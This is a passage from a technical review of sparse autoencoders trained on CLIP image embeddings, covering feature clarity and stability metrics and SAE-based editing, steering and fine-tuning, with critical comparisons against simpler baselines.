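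Results with a different similarity measure support this explanation. When Pach and colleagues used CLIP instead of DINOv2 to measure similarity, the raw coordinates averaged 0.481, close to the CLIP baseline of 0.485 that Qin and colleagues separately report for ImageNet as a whole. The SAE with 3,072 latents averages 0.62 with CLIP. This covers about 27% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score of 1, compared with 22% with DINOv2, so the two measures give similar results for the SAE's latents.

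A fairer comparison would keep only the highest 2.6% of each coordinate's activations and set the rest to zero, to match how often an average latent fires in the SAE of the same size. Until someone runs this comparison, the best evidence is the user survey by Rao and colleagues described earlier, which favoured the latents but covered only nine coordinates.

A commenter on Daujotas's post raised a related objection, relaying a remark by Gabriel Goh, a co-author of the original CLIP paper. Goh had said that CLIP's neurons are surprisingly sparse, so they may be a stronger baseline for an SAE to beat than neurons in language models are. According to the commenter, this sparsity is why earlier researchers could find meaningful neurons in CLIP without an SAE.

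The remark is second-hand and comes with no measurements. It probably refers to hidden neurons, which have an activation function that acts on each neuron separately. The final embedding has no such function, and CLIP's loss doesn't push the embedding's coordinates to line up with concepts. The objection is therefore more serious for SAEs on inner layers. Pach and colleagues don't answer it there either, because their inner-layer baseline uses the coordinates of the class token between layers, not the hidden neurons.

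### Best scores and average scores

The best latent in a larger dictionary usually scores higher, but the average latent does not keep improving. The table gives the scores, measured using DINOv2, for SAEs on the final embedding with 20 active latents.

| Expansion factor | BatchTopK: average | BatchTopK: worst to best | Matryoshka: average | Matryoshka: worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.82 |
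| 4 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.78 | 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.85 | 0.19 | −0.07 to 0.91 |
| 64 | 0.13 | −0.10 to 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 to 1.00 |

Pach and colleagues emphasise the best scores, but a perfect score may come from a latent that hardly ever fires. If a latent fires on exactly two test images, its score is the similarity of those two, which is close to 1 for near-identical photographs and can be negative for very different ones. Latents in the largest dictionaries fire so rarely on average that some probably fire on just two or three images. This would explain why the best scores rise while the worst ones fall.

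These changes in the average are small compared with the effect of stricter sparsity, described in the previous section. Matryoshka training also raised the average at expansion factors up to 16, but it lowered explained variance by 1 to 3 percentage points.

### Does building sparsity into CLIP give clearer features?

Qin and colleagues expected features to be clearer if CLIP learned them during its own training than if an SAE extracted them later. Their Sparse CLIP widens ordinary CLIP's final projection from 768 outputs to 55,296 and applies ReLU so that no output can be negative. The training loss stays the same, with no sparsity penalty.

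The outputs become sparse because the loss pushes down the similarity between an image and a wrong caption. Neither vector has negative numbers, so the terms in their dot product can't cancel out, and the similarity can be near zero only if the two have very little activity on the same outputs. Qin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that contrastive training with non-negative outputs is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method for splitting data into parts that are added together but never subtracted.

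In trials with a smaller model and 15 million image–text pairs, both changes were necessary. ReLU alone reduced accuracy, and widening alone left every output active and didn't improve accuracy. Adding an L1 penalty or a TopK rule made the outputs very sparse from the start of training and lowered accuracy compared with ReLU.

To compare Sparse CLIP with released SAEs, Qin and colleagues used a measure called Clarity, which they took from earlier work by Dreyer and colleagues:

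$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F} \frac{1}{n_j(n_j-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} s_{ab}$$

F is the set of features that fire on at least two images, $n_j$ is the number of images on which feature j fires, and $s_{ab}$ is the similarity of images a and b in OpenAI's original CLIP. The inner sum covers only the images on which the feature fires. Unlike the monosemanticity score, Clarity gives all activations above 0.001 the same weight.

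| Model | Clarity, ImageNet | Clarity, web images | Features that fire on at least two ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset baseline | 0.485 | 0.422 | – |
| *Prisma* SAE (class token, layer 11) | 0.519 | 0.509 | 45.1% |
| Daujotas's SAE | 0.521 | 0.450 | 41.0% |
| Sparse CLIP | 0.549 | 0.542 | 88.3% |
| Sparse CLIP, sparser version | 0.559 | 0.557 | 85.5% |

Both versions of Sparse CLIP score higher than the SAEs on both datasets. But Qin and colleagues compare their own new method with two older SAEs, under conditions that favour Sparse CLIP. The web images come from MetaCLIP, the collection used to train Sparse CLIP. The *Prisma* SAE was trained only on ImageNet and uses a smaller CLIP model.

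The SAEs are also much less sparse, which probably lowers their Clarity. In the sparser version of Sparse CLIP, an average active feature fires on about 0.7% of ImageNet images, compared with about 4% for the *Prisma* SAE, assuming it has 49,152 latents, and at least 15% for Daujotas's. Pach and colleagues found that scores rise as latents fire on fewer images, so some of Sparse CLIP's advantage may come from its sparsity alone. A fair test would include an SAE trained on the final embedding of the same ViT-L/14, with latents that fire on a similar share of images to Sparse CLIP's features.

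Even if Sparse CLIP did better in a fair comparison, that wouldn't show what existing CLIP models have learned. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that findings about their sparse models don't transfer directly to ordinary ones.

### What the strongest images hide

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report a real latent like the polar bear example above, from a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents trained on CLIP ViT-L/14 image features. Latent 6453 activates most strongly on polar bears and ice, but its weaker activations include sports and food. It ranks 426th by monosemanticity, in the top 6% of the dictionary, so even a relatively high score doesn't rule out this kind of mixture.

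This example was chosen to illustrate a new training method, so we don't know how common such latents are. The method adds a loss term that falls as the batch's average monosemanticity score rises. With this term, the latent responds mostly to bears at every activation strength.

An SAE trained to raise the score will do well on it, so judging it requires a separate measure. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used class purity, the share of a latent's images that belong to its most common class. Purity rose for every encoder and SAE type they tried, with the largest gain from 0.152 to 0.723. This is good evidence for latents that represent objects, but a latent for stripes or long fur should have low purity even if it detects them perfectly.

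The top images can also leave unclear which part of a picture a latent responds to. A latent whose images all show dogs might respond to the whole animal or only to a patch of fur. Ro and colleagues call this difference information scope, and they measure it with a Contextual Dependency Score:

1. Take the five images that activate the latent most.
2. Enlarge each one slightly and cut out two crops, one shifted diagonally by a single patch. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels.
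3. Map the latent's activation on these shared patches in each crop.
4. Measure how far the activation has to move to turn one map into the other, and divide by the diagonal of the shared area.

In ViT-B/16, the shared area is 13 patches wide, with a diagonal of about 18.4, so the score would be 0.27 if all the activation moved by five patches. A latent for fur should keep activating on the fur and score near zero. A high score indicates that the latent depends on the wider picture. Ro and colleagues link high-scoring latents to a few patch tokens with unusually large values. Earlier work found that such tokens carry information about the whole image, and their positions can jump when the crop shifts by one patch.

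Most latents had low scores, but a separate group scored high. Ro and colleagues removed each group and retested the embeddings. They found that the low-scoring latents carried mainly fine spatial detail, while the high-scoring ones carried mainly the overall scene.

These SAEs were trained on patch tokens, where each latent has an activation at every position. An SAE on the final embedding has only one activation per latent for the whole image, so this score can't be computed. One could instead cover parts of the image, run it through CLIP again and see when the latent stops firing. A commenter on Daujotas's post similarly suggested tracing the pixels that cause a latent to activate.

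### Would another run find the same latents?

Two SAEs trained on the same embeddings can learn different dictionaries, because each starts from different random directions. Even if they learn the same directions, latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 3,047 in the other. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore pair each latent with one in the other dictionary before comparing them:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j \cdot d'_{\pi(j)}$$

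Here $d_j$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs, m is the number of latents, and π assigns each latent a different partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total. If all directions have length 1, identical dictionaries score 1, whatever the order of their latents.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 latents on SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point. The average stability was 0.16 for all latents, but 0.92 for the 512 latents with the highest average activation in each SAE. These 512 account for about 99% of all activation, so nearly everything that affects an average reconstruction is similar across the five SAEs.

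The two figures imply that the remaining 3,584 latents have an average match of about 0.05. Optimally pairing the same number of random directions would give a higher average, about 0.12, if the embedding has 768 numbers. The match is possibly this low because the paper allows decoder directions to have lengths below 1, which would reduce the dot products of rarely used latents. The exact value is therefore hard to interpret, but there is no sign that the rare latents recur across runs.

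We also expect rare latents to capture the finest distinctions. Papadimitriou and colleagues give "red" and "two women" as examples of heavily used latents, and "yaks" and "valentines day hearts" as examples of rare ones. So a researcher can't count on another run having a latent for yaks.

A latent that doesn't recur can still represent something real. If the embeddings contained 20,000 rare features and each run found a random 3,500 of them, every latent would represent a real feature, but only about one in six would appear in a second run. There may also be several equally good ways to divide up the same variation, as in the (3, 5) example, and each run finds a different one. The stability score can't distinguish between these explanations, and it also counts a latent as unstable if another run splits it in two.

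The results may not carry over to CLIP image embeddings, because SigLIP2 is a different model and the training data mixed images with captions. The mixture could have made the top 512 latents look more stable, since some of the most active latents mainly separate images from text, which an SAE trained only on images wouldn't need to do.

Papadimitriou and colleagues included CLIP in a second experiment, which varied the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5. The ratio affected how many latents responded to each kind of input, but the most used latents stayed in similar places on a two-dimensional map of the dictionary. This suggests that these latents don't depend much on the mixture, but the comparison was by eye, with no stability score for CLIP.

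### Similar directions can behave differently

Matched latents could fire on different images even at a stability of 0.92, because stability measures only how similar their decoder directions are. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents have the same effect by removing a latent's contribution from one layer of an image network, recording how the network's output changed, and repeating this with the matching latent from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first.

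Li used inner layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs and 2,560 matched pairs in each of three setups. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setup. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions, so the passes are not due to chance.

Li also found a cheaper way to predict the result, which compares what the two latents add at the edited layer:

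$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

In this formula, c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all inputs, and r is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. Predicting a pass whenever the error was at most 0.25 was wrong for no more than 1.3% of pairs in any setup.

For SAEs on the final embedding, the formula gives the error directly, because no layers follow and removing a latent changes the embedding by exactly that latent's contribution. If c is 0.92, the average for the 512 most used SigLIP2 latents, and the activations are equal in size, a pair passes only if ρ is at least 0.95. The two latents would have to fire on nearly the same inputs at nearly the same strengths. Papadimitriou and colleagues didn't measure whether they do.

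Li's pass rates also provide little evidence about rare features. Li included only latents that were active on at least 8 of 500 images in each of two test sets, which usually excluded anything that appears in much less than 1.6% of photographs.

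## What happens when features are changed?

Changing one latent's activation often changes a generated picture in a recognisable way, such as by changing the time of day. Editing latents can also raise CLIP's classification accuracy by a few percentage points. But simpler methods that don't need an SAE usually did about as well when researchers compared them with these edits. The SAE's clearest advantage is that it can remove one object from an embedding while keeping another.

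### An edit, step by step

To change feature j in an image embedding x:

1. Encode x to get the activations z, and decode them to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Store the residual, $x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change one activation from $z_j$ to $z'_j$.
4. Decode the changed activations.
5. Add the residual back.
6. Pass the result to a classifier, an image search or an image generator that takes CLIP embeddings as input.

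Steps 4 and 5 give

$$x' = \big(W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{pre}}\big) + (x - \hat{x})$$

Since $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$, everything except the changed latent cancels out:

$$x' = x + (z'_j - z_j)\,d_j$$

The edit therefore just adds a multiple of one decoder direction to the original embedding, so the reconstruction error doesn't affect the edit. An SAE that explains 10% of the variance would produce the same edit as one that explains 99%, if $d_j$ and the change in activation were the same. A good edit is evidence that the direction is useful, but not that the SAE reconstructs embeddings well.

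Without step 5, the reconstruction error becomes part of the edit. In the earlier example, "dogs on grass" alone reconstructs (3, 5) with an activation of 5.8. Raising the activation to 6.8 should add (0.6, 0.8) to the embedding, which gives (3.6, 5.8) when the residual is included. Without the residual, the result is (4.08, 5.44), a change of (1.08, 0.44) from the original embedding.

Restoring the residual also has a drawback. If the SAE captured only part of a concept, the rest may be in the residual or in other latents, so setting one activation to zero doesn't necessarily remove the concept.

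### Pictures generated from edited embeddings

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas passed edited embeddings to the image generator Kandinsky 2.2. Daujotas restored the residual because pictures lost aesthetic detail without it. The edits could transfer a subject from one photo to another or change the number of subjects. Daujotas also applied hundreds of edits to one picture. Their order doesn't matter because, by the equation above, their combined effect is a sum of decoder directions.

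Daujotas generated an "icon" to preview each latent's effect, adding the latent to a standard template picture at 7.5 times its highest activation in the dataset. A human reviewer judged that 88% of 200 randomly sampled icons clearly showed the intended change, with a sampling error of about 4.5 percentage points either way.

The icons for some latents stayed very close to the template. These latents tended to represent text or fine compression artefacts. Kandinsky might be unable to draw such features even if the embedding contains them, so the SAE may not be the cause.

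The generator can also make a latent look better than it is, because Kandinsky produces plausible pictures from whatever embedding it receives and may add fur, lighting and a background that the latent doesn't encode. Each icon is made with the latent at 7.5 times its maximum activation in the dataset, so it shows the effect of moving far along the latent's direction rather than what the latent contributes to an ordinary photograph. A user of the demo reported that adding features tends to push the embedding well outside the range the generator can handle, which spoils the picture.

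A stricter test would show reviewers an icon and several sets of top images, each from a different latent, and ask which set matches the icon. It should include icons made from random directions of the same length, because these might also produce clear changes.

For the later SAE, Daujotas set each latent to a fixed value between 20 and 150 and cut the template's activations to a fifth, so that the new feature would dominate. Daujotas found these settings by trial and error, and Stable Cascade, another generator, needed slightly different ones. Daujotas also chose pictures to examine by looking for interesting cases, and acknowledged that this could miss unexpected behaviour.

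Daujotas also tried using latents as rules, for example to prevent natural disasters from appearing in pictures of certain subjects. Daujotas reported that the rules worked well but gave no measurements.

### Editing groups of latents

The later SAE has about 60 active latents per image, and several may encode nuances of the same subject. If we turn down one of four cat latents, the other three still describe a cat. Daujotas therefore sorted each image's active latents into groups and edited each group as a unit:

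1. Scale the decoder directions of the active latents to length 1.
2. Sort them into k groups with spherical k-means, which puts directions with a high cosine similarity together. Latents with higher activations count for more.
3. Repeat this for a range of values of k.
4. Choose the largest k for which every group's activations add up to at least a threshold τ:

$$\min_{c}\; \sum_{i \in C_c} z_i \;\ge\; \tau$$

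Here $C_c$ is the set of latents in group c. Thresholds of 20 and 5 were the most useful for this SAE.

The rule assumes that a latent's activation indicates how much it matters to the picture. Daujotas's edits support this assumption. Lowering the activation of fog latents thinned the fog, and lowering the activation of animal latents shrank the animal until it disappeared.

However, the rule can combine unrelated features. Suppose an image activates three latents for cats (12, 9 and 6), two for patterned fabric (12 and 8) and one for fog (3). Three groups would have totals of 27, 20 and 3, so the fog group's total is too low even at τ = 5. With two groups, the fog latent has to join the cats or the fabric, and the control for that group also changes the fog.

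The groups are also specific to one image. Another photograph of a cat has different active latents, so its groups have to be worked out and interpreted again. Daujotas didn't measure whether groups give better edits than single latents, or than random groups with the same total activation.

People can at least use the generated pictures to correct a wrong label. Daujotas had labelled a leopard in a demo image as a tiger, but a commenter noticed that the cats in the edited pictures were always spotted or black, never striped.

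### How many latents can steer CLIP?

Most latents may have little specific effect on what CLIP recognises. Joseph and colleagues tested this on inner layers of ViT-B/32, so their results don't apply directly to the final embedding. They set one latent to a high activation on every patch, let the network finish processing the image, and compared its output with 5,000 words to measure how much each word's probability changed.

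The steerability score is based on the squares of these changes. If an edit moves all the probability evenly onto n words, the score is about 1/n. A latent counts as steerable if it scores above 0.10, which corresponds to about ten words or fewer.

Of the 12,000 latents sampled at layer 11, 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these moved essentially all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". Some non-steerable latents had almost no effect, and others spread the probability over many words, sometimes thousands. A non-steerable latent could still be meaningful, because the vocabulary might lack the right word or the latent might work only in combination with others.

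Joseph and colleagues found that similar proportions of neurons and SAE latents were steerable, but the latents gave access to far more concepts. In a sample of a quarter of each, the latents covered about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons about 50. The sample included only 192 neurons, though, so there was about one word for every 4 neurons and one for every 22 latents. The SAE's advantage comes from having 64 times as many directions to try. Comparing the latents with 12,000 random directions would show how much of that advantage depends on the SAE having learned good directions.

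They also tested whether removing latents could correct mistakes. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour can mislead CLIP when it classifies people by gender. The researchers used labelled images to find latents that were more active for blond hair, then set them to zero. Accuracy for the worst-performing combination of gender and hair colour rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at the best layers. The same procedure with neurons reached at most 78.9%.

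The gain is small in absolute terms. All the published accuracies for this group are multiples of 1/180, so if it contains 180 photographs, six more of them were classified correctly with the SAE. On Waterbirds, where the background is misleading, accuracy on the worst group rose from 22.4% to 24.6% at the best layer and did not improve at layer 11. It rose further, to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, when the researchers let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4 points.

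The results were better for typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on a picture. Removing 495 of the SAE's 49,152 latents raised accuracy on three test sets from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. An existing defence, which adds a learned token before each class name, scored 73%, 66% and 83%, so removing latents was better only on the second test set. Using both together gave 73%, 67% and 88%.

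### Testing a gender classifier and an image search

Zaigrajew and colleagues edited latents to find out what a classifier had learned. They trained a single-layer classifier to predict gender from the CLIP embeddings of CelebA photographs, and it reached an F1 score of about 0.99. They then raised the activations of latents named "bearded", "glasses" and "blonde" for one woman and one man. Raising "bearded" and "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and raising "blonde" moved it towards female. These shifts agreed with their statistical analysis of the dataset.

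With a classifier this simple, we can calculate the effect without editing any photographs. If w is the classifier's weight vector, the edit changes its score, before conversion to a probability, by

$$(z'_j - z_j)\; w \cdot d_j$$

This is the same for every face, so the dot product $w \cdot d_j$ contains all the information. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that the levels at which the probabilities flatten out help quantify the associations. But a probability always flattens out near 0 or 1 if the score keeps rising or falling, so the level would be informative only if they rescaled the edited embeddings to a fixed length.

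The directions may also mix several features. If most blonde people in the SAE's training images were women, the "blonde" direction could include some of what CLIP uses to represent women. The classifier might then respond to that part instead of the hair. Zaigrajew and colleagues don't compare the latents with a simpler alternative, such as the text embedding of "blonde".

They also edited the embedding of a query photograph in an image search. The photograph showed an Irish police vehicle, and they raised its "germany" latent from 0.3 to 20 and then to 30. The original photograph remained the closest match, but the next match became a German police vehicle. These edits are very large. The centred embeddings have an average length of about 27.7, so the change to 30 adds a vector longer than a typical embedding. If that vector is perpendicular to an original embedding of average length, the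 edited embedding has a cosine similarity of only about 0.68 to the original. This was again a single example, and they did not compare the edit with a simpler method, such as adding the word "germany" to the query.

### Steering without labels

*Beyond Interpretability* describes Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), an edit that needs no feature names or labels. Its input is the class token from CLIP's last layer, before the projection to the final embedding. VS2 amplifies every active latent by the same factor γ, multiplies the resulting change by λ and adds it to the original embedding. It then rescales the result to the original embedding's length.

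Before the length is restored, the result is

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(\hat{x} - b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$$

For an accurate SAE, $\hat{x}$ is close to x, so we can rewrite this as

$$x' \approx (1 + \alpha)\left(x - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,b_{\text{pre}}\right)$$

Restoring the length cancels the factor 1 + α, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is close to the average embedding. With α = 1, VS2 therefore does almost the same thing as subtracting half the average from every embedding. This could help if the average image matches some class names better than others, because CLIP would otherwise choose those classes too often.

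Subtracting an average doesn't require an SAE. The paper derives the connection between VS2 and mean subtraction and describes VS2 as moving each image away from the average, but its main comparison doesn't include plain mean subtraction. We therefore can't tell whether the learned features contribute to the gains.

The table gives accuracy with ViT-B/32 on nine datasets. The shared SAE was trained on CIFAR-100, the birds and Tiny-ImageNet together.

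| Dataset | CLIP alone | VS2, SAE trained on this dataset | VS2, shared SAE | VS2, shared SAE with error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.5% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 51.8% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 58.4% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 24.9% |
| Food | 80.7% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 80.7% |
| Flowers | 63.7% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
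| Caltech-101 (objects) | 78.5% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 51.8% | 54.8% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 31.6% | 34.7% | 30.8% | 31.4% |

VS2 improves accuracy on all nine datasets, by 0.5 to 3.4 points, when it uses an SAE trained on unlabelled images from the same dataset. With the shared SAE, accuracy falls on four datasets, including the bird dataset that SAE was trained on. The shared SAE's FVU on the bird dataset is about 1.93, so its reconstructions are worse than using the average embedding for every image.

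The last column shows results when the edit is skipped for any image whose own FVU is above a limit. This prevents nearly all the harm, but it also removes nearly all the gains on datasets the SAE wasn't trained on. With the limit, the edit is skipped for almost all aircraft and scene images but still applied to 63% of the satellite images, where accuracy remains slightly below CLIP's.

CLIP's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 56.6% to 36.3% when reconstructions replaced the original class tokens without the residual added back. Amplifying the latents before reconstruction gave only 39.5%.

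Other methods that adapt CLIP without labels do about as well or better. On CIFAR-100 and the birds, VS2 is within 0.4 points of the best. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reaches 58.1%, compared with 61.4% for an ensemble (presumably of several prompts) and 63.2% for C-TPT, which tunes the prompt to each test image. VS2 needs much less computation than prompt tuning, adding only about 0.05% to CLIP's own.

A more selective version, VS2++, finds the 50 training images most similar to each test image. It averages the latents of the images that CLIP assigns to the most common class among them, subtracts the average for the rest, and uses the difference to steer. This raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16 points. But the same procedure gains about as much with CLIP embeddings instead of latents (77.2% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for VS2++).

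That similarity is unsurprising, because decoding the difference between average activations gives the difference between the average reconstructions. Apart from the size of the edit, VS2++ therefore differs from ordinary steering only in what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Across three datasets and two CLIP models, VS2++ did better in four of six comparisons. Two of those leads were under 0.2 points. The other two, both on birds, were 4.9 and 3.1 points, so the SAE may filter out something unhelpful there.

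### Keeping only what a caption mentions

A caption usually describes only part of a picture, but CLIP compares it with an embedding of the whole picture. Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *TEVI*, train a small network that reads the caption's embedding and gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1. They multiply the activations by these weights and decode the result:

$$x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,(z \odot m) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

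where m holds the weights and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. They don't restore the residual, which would bring back information that the caption doesn't mention. Reconstruction quality therefore matters here, unlike in Daujotas's edits.

The first test of the method used artificial pictures of digits with known attributes. When the caption mentioned whether a digit had been thickened or thinned, this could still be identified from the edited embedding 99.1% of the time. When the caption left it out, accuracy fell to 54.3%. Guessing would give 33.3%, so the edit had removed much but not all of the information.

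The experiments on real photographs use a ViT-B/16 CLIP trained on about 12 million captioned images and an SAE with k = 128 trained on its embeddings. The main baseline is a network that weights the embedding's raw coordinates instead of SAE latents. Both editing methods only reorder CLIP's ten best matches. DOCCI and IIW are collections of photographs with long, detailed captions.

| Test | CLIP alone | Weights on raw coordinates | Weights on SAE latents |
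|---|---|---|---|
| DOCCI: right caption ranked first | 20.4% | 24.3% | 24.5% |
| DOCCI: right image ranked first | 7.2% | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| IIW: right caption ranked first | 51.0% | 56.9% | 55.5% |
| IIW: right image ranked first | 16.9% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Edited embedding is closer to the named object | – | 55.6% | 79.4% |

Both methods improve on CLIP, but using an SAE instead of the raw coordinates makes almost no difference to retrieval. The SAE does help in the test in the last row, which used photographs whose captions name two objects. Mahajan and colleagues edited each embedding to keep one object and checked whether the result was closer to that object than to the other. The SAE succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the raw coordinates and 50% by chance.

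This is probably because each coordinate mixes many concepts, so turning one down affects them all, while turning down a latent can affect mainly one concept. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that noisy captions and imperfect separation of concepts may explain why better selectivity doesn't improve retrieval. They also say the method remains difficult to extend to CLIP models trained on billions of images.

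### Protecting features during fine-tuning

An SAE can also limit how CLIP changes during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raises a ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3%, but its average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches, falls slightly. Fine-tuning also changes the embeddings so much that an SAE trained on the original model has an FVU of 1.28 on the new ones.

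*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* adds two penalties to the training loss. With r for the embedding, s for its latent activations and Δ for the change since before fine-tuning, one of them is

$$\big\|\Delta r - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta s\big\|^2$$

One fine-tuning penalty is the squared change in the residual, which discourages changes that the SAE can't express. The other penalises latents that weren't active on the image before fine-tuning. The network can still strengthen or weaken existing features, and it can run without the SAE after training.

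| Method | ImageNet | Average of four altered versions | Wildlife photos, new conditions (F1) | Satellite images, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% | 11.0 | 18.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 35.6 | 40.2% |
| Penalty on the squared change in the embedding | 82.8% | 64.5% | 34.7 | 42.8% |
| Limit on changes outside the main PCA directions | 82.6% | 64.5% | – | – |
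| SAE penalties | 82.9% | 64.6% | 38.1 | 42.8% |

The SAE penalties prevent the loss of accuracy, but so does penalising any change to the embedding. The two methods differ by 0.1 points on the altered versions of ImageNet, a gap the paper calls marginal, and don't differ on satellite images. The SAE has a clearer lead on the wildlife photographs, which CLIP classifies very badly without fine-tuning. That result had a standard deviation of 1.6 between runs, and other published methods score about 37.

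The paper argues that the SAE makes the changes easier to control and inspect. After fine-tuning with the SAE penalties, 78% of the original features are still in use, compared with 67% under the simple penalty. However, the SAE penalties directly reward keeping the original features in use, so the higher figure isn't independent evidence that fine-tuning preserved what the model had learned. In one example, the original model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. Fine-tuning strengthened a latent for pirate ships and weakened one for schooners, which corrected the error while keeping both latents active.
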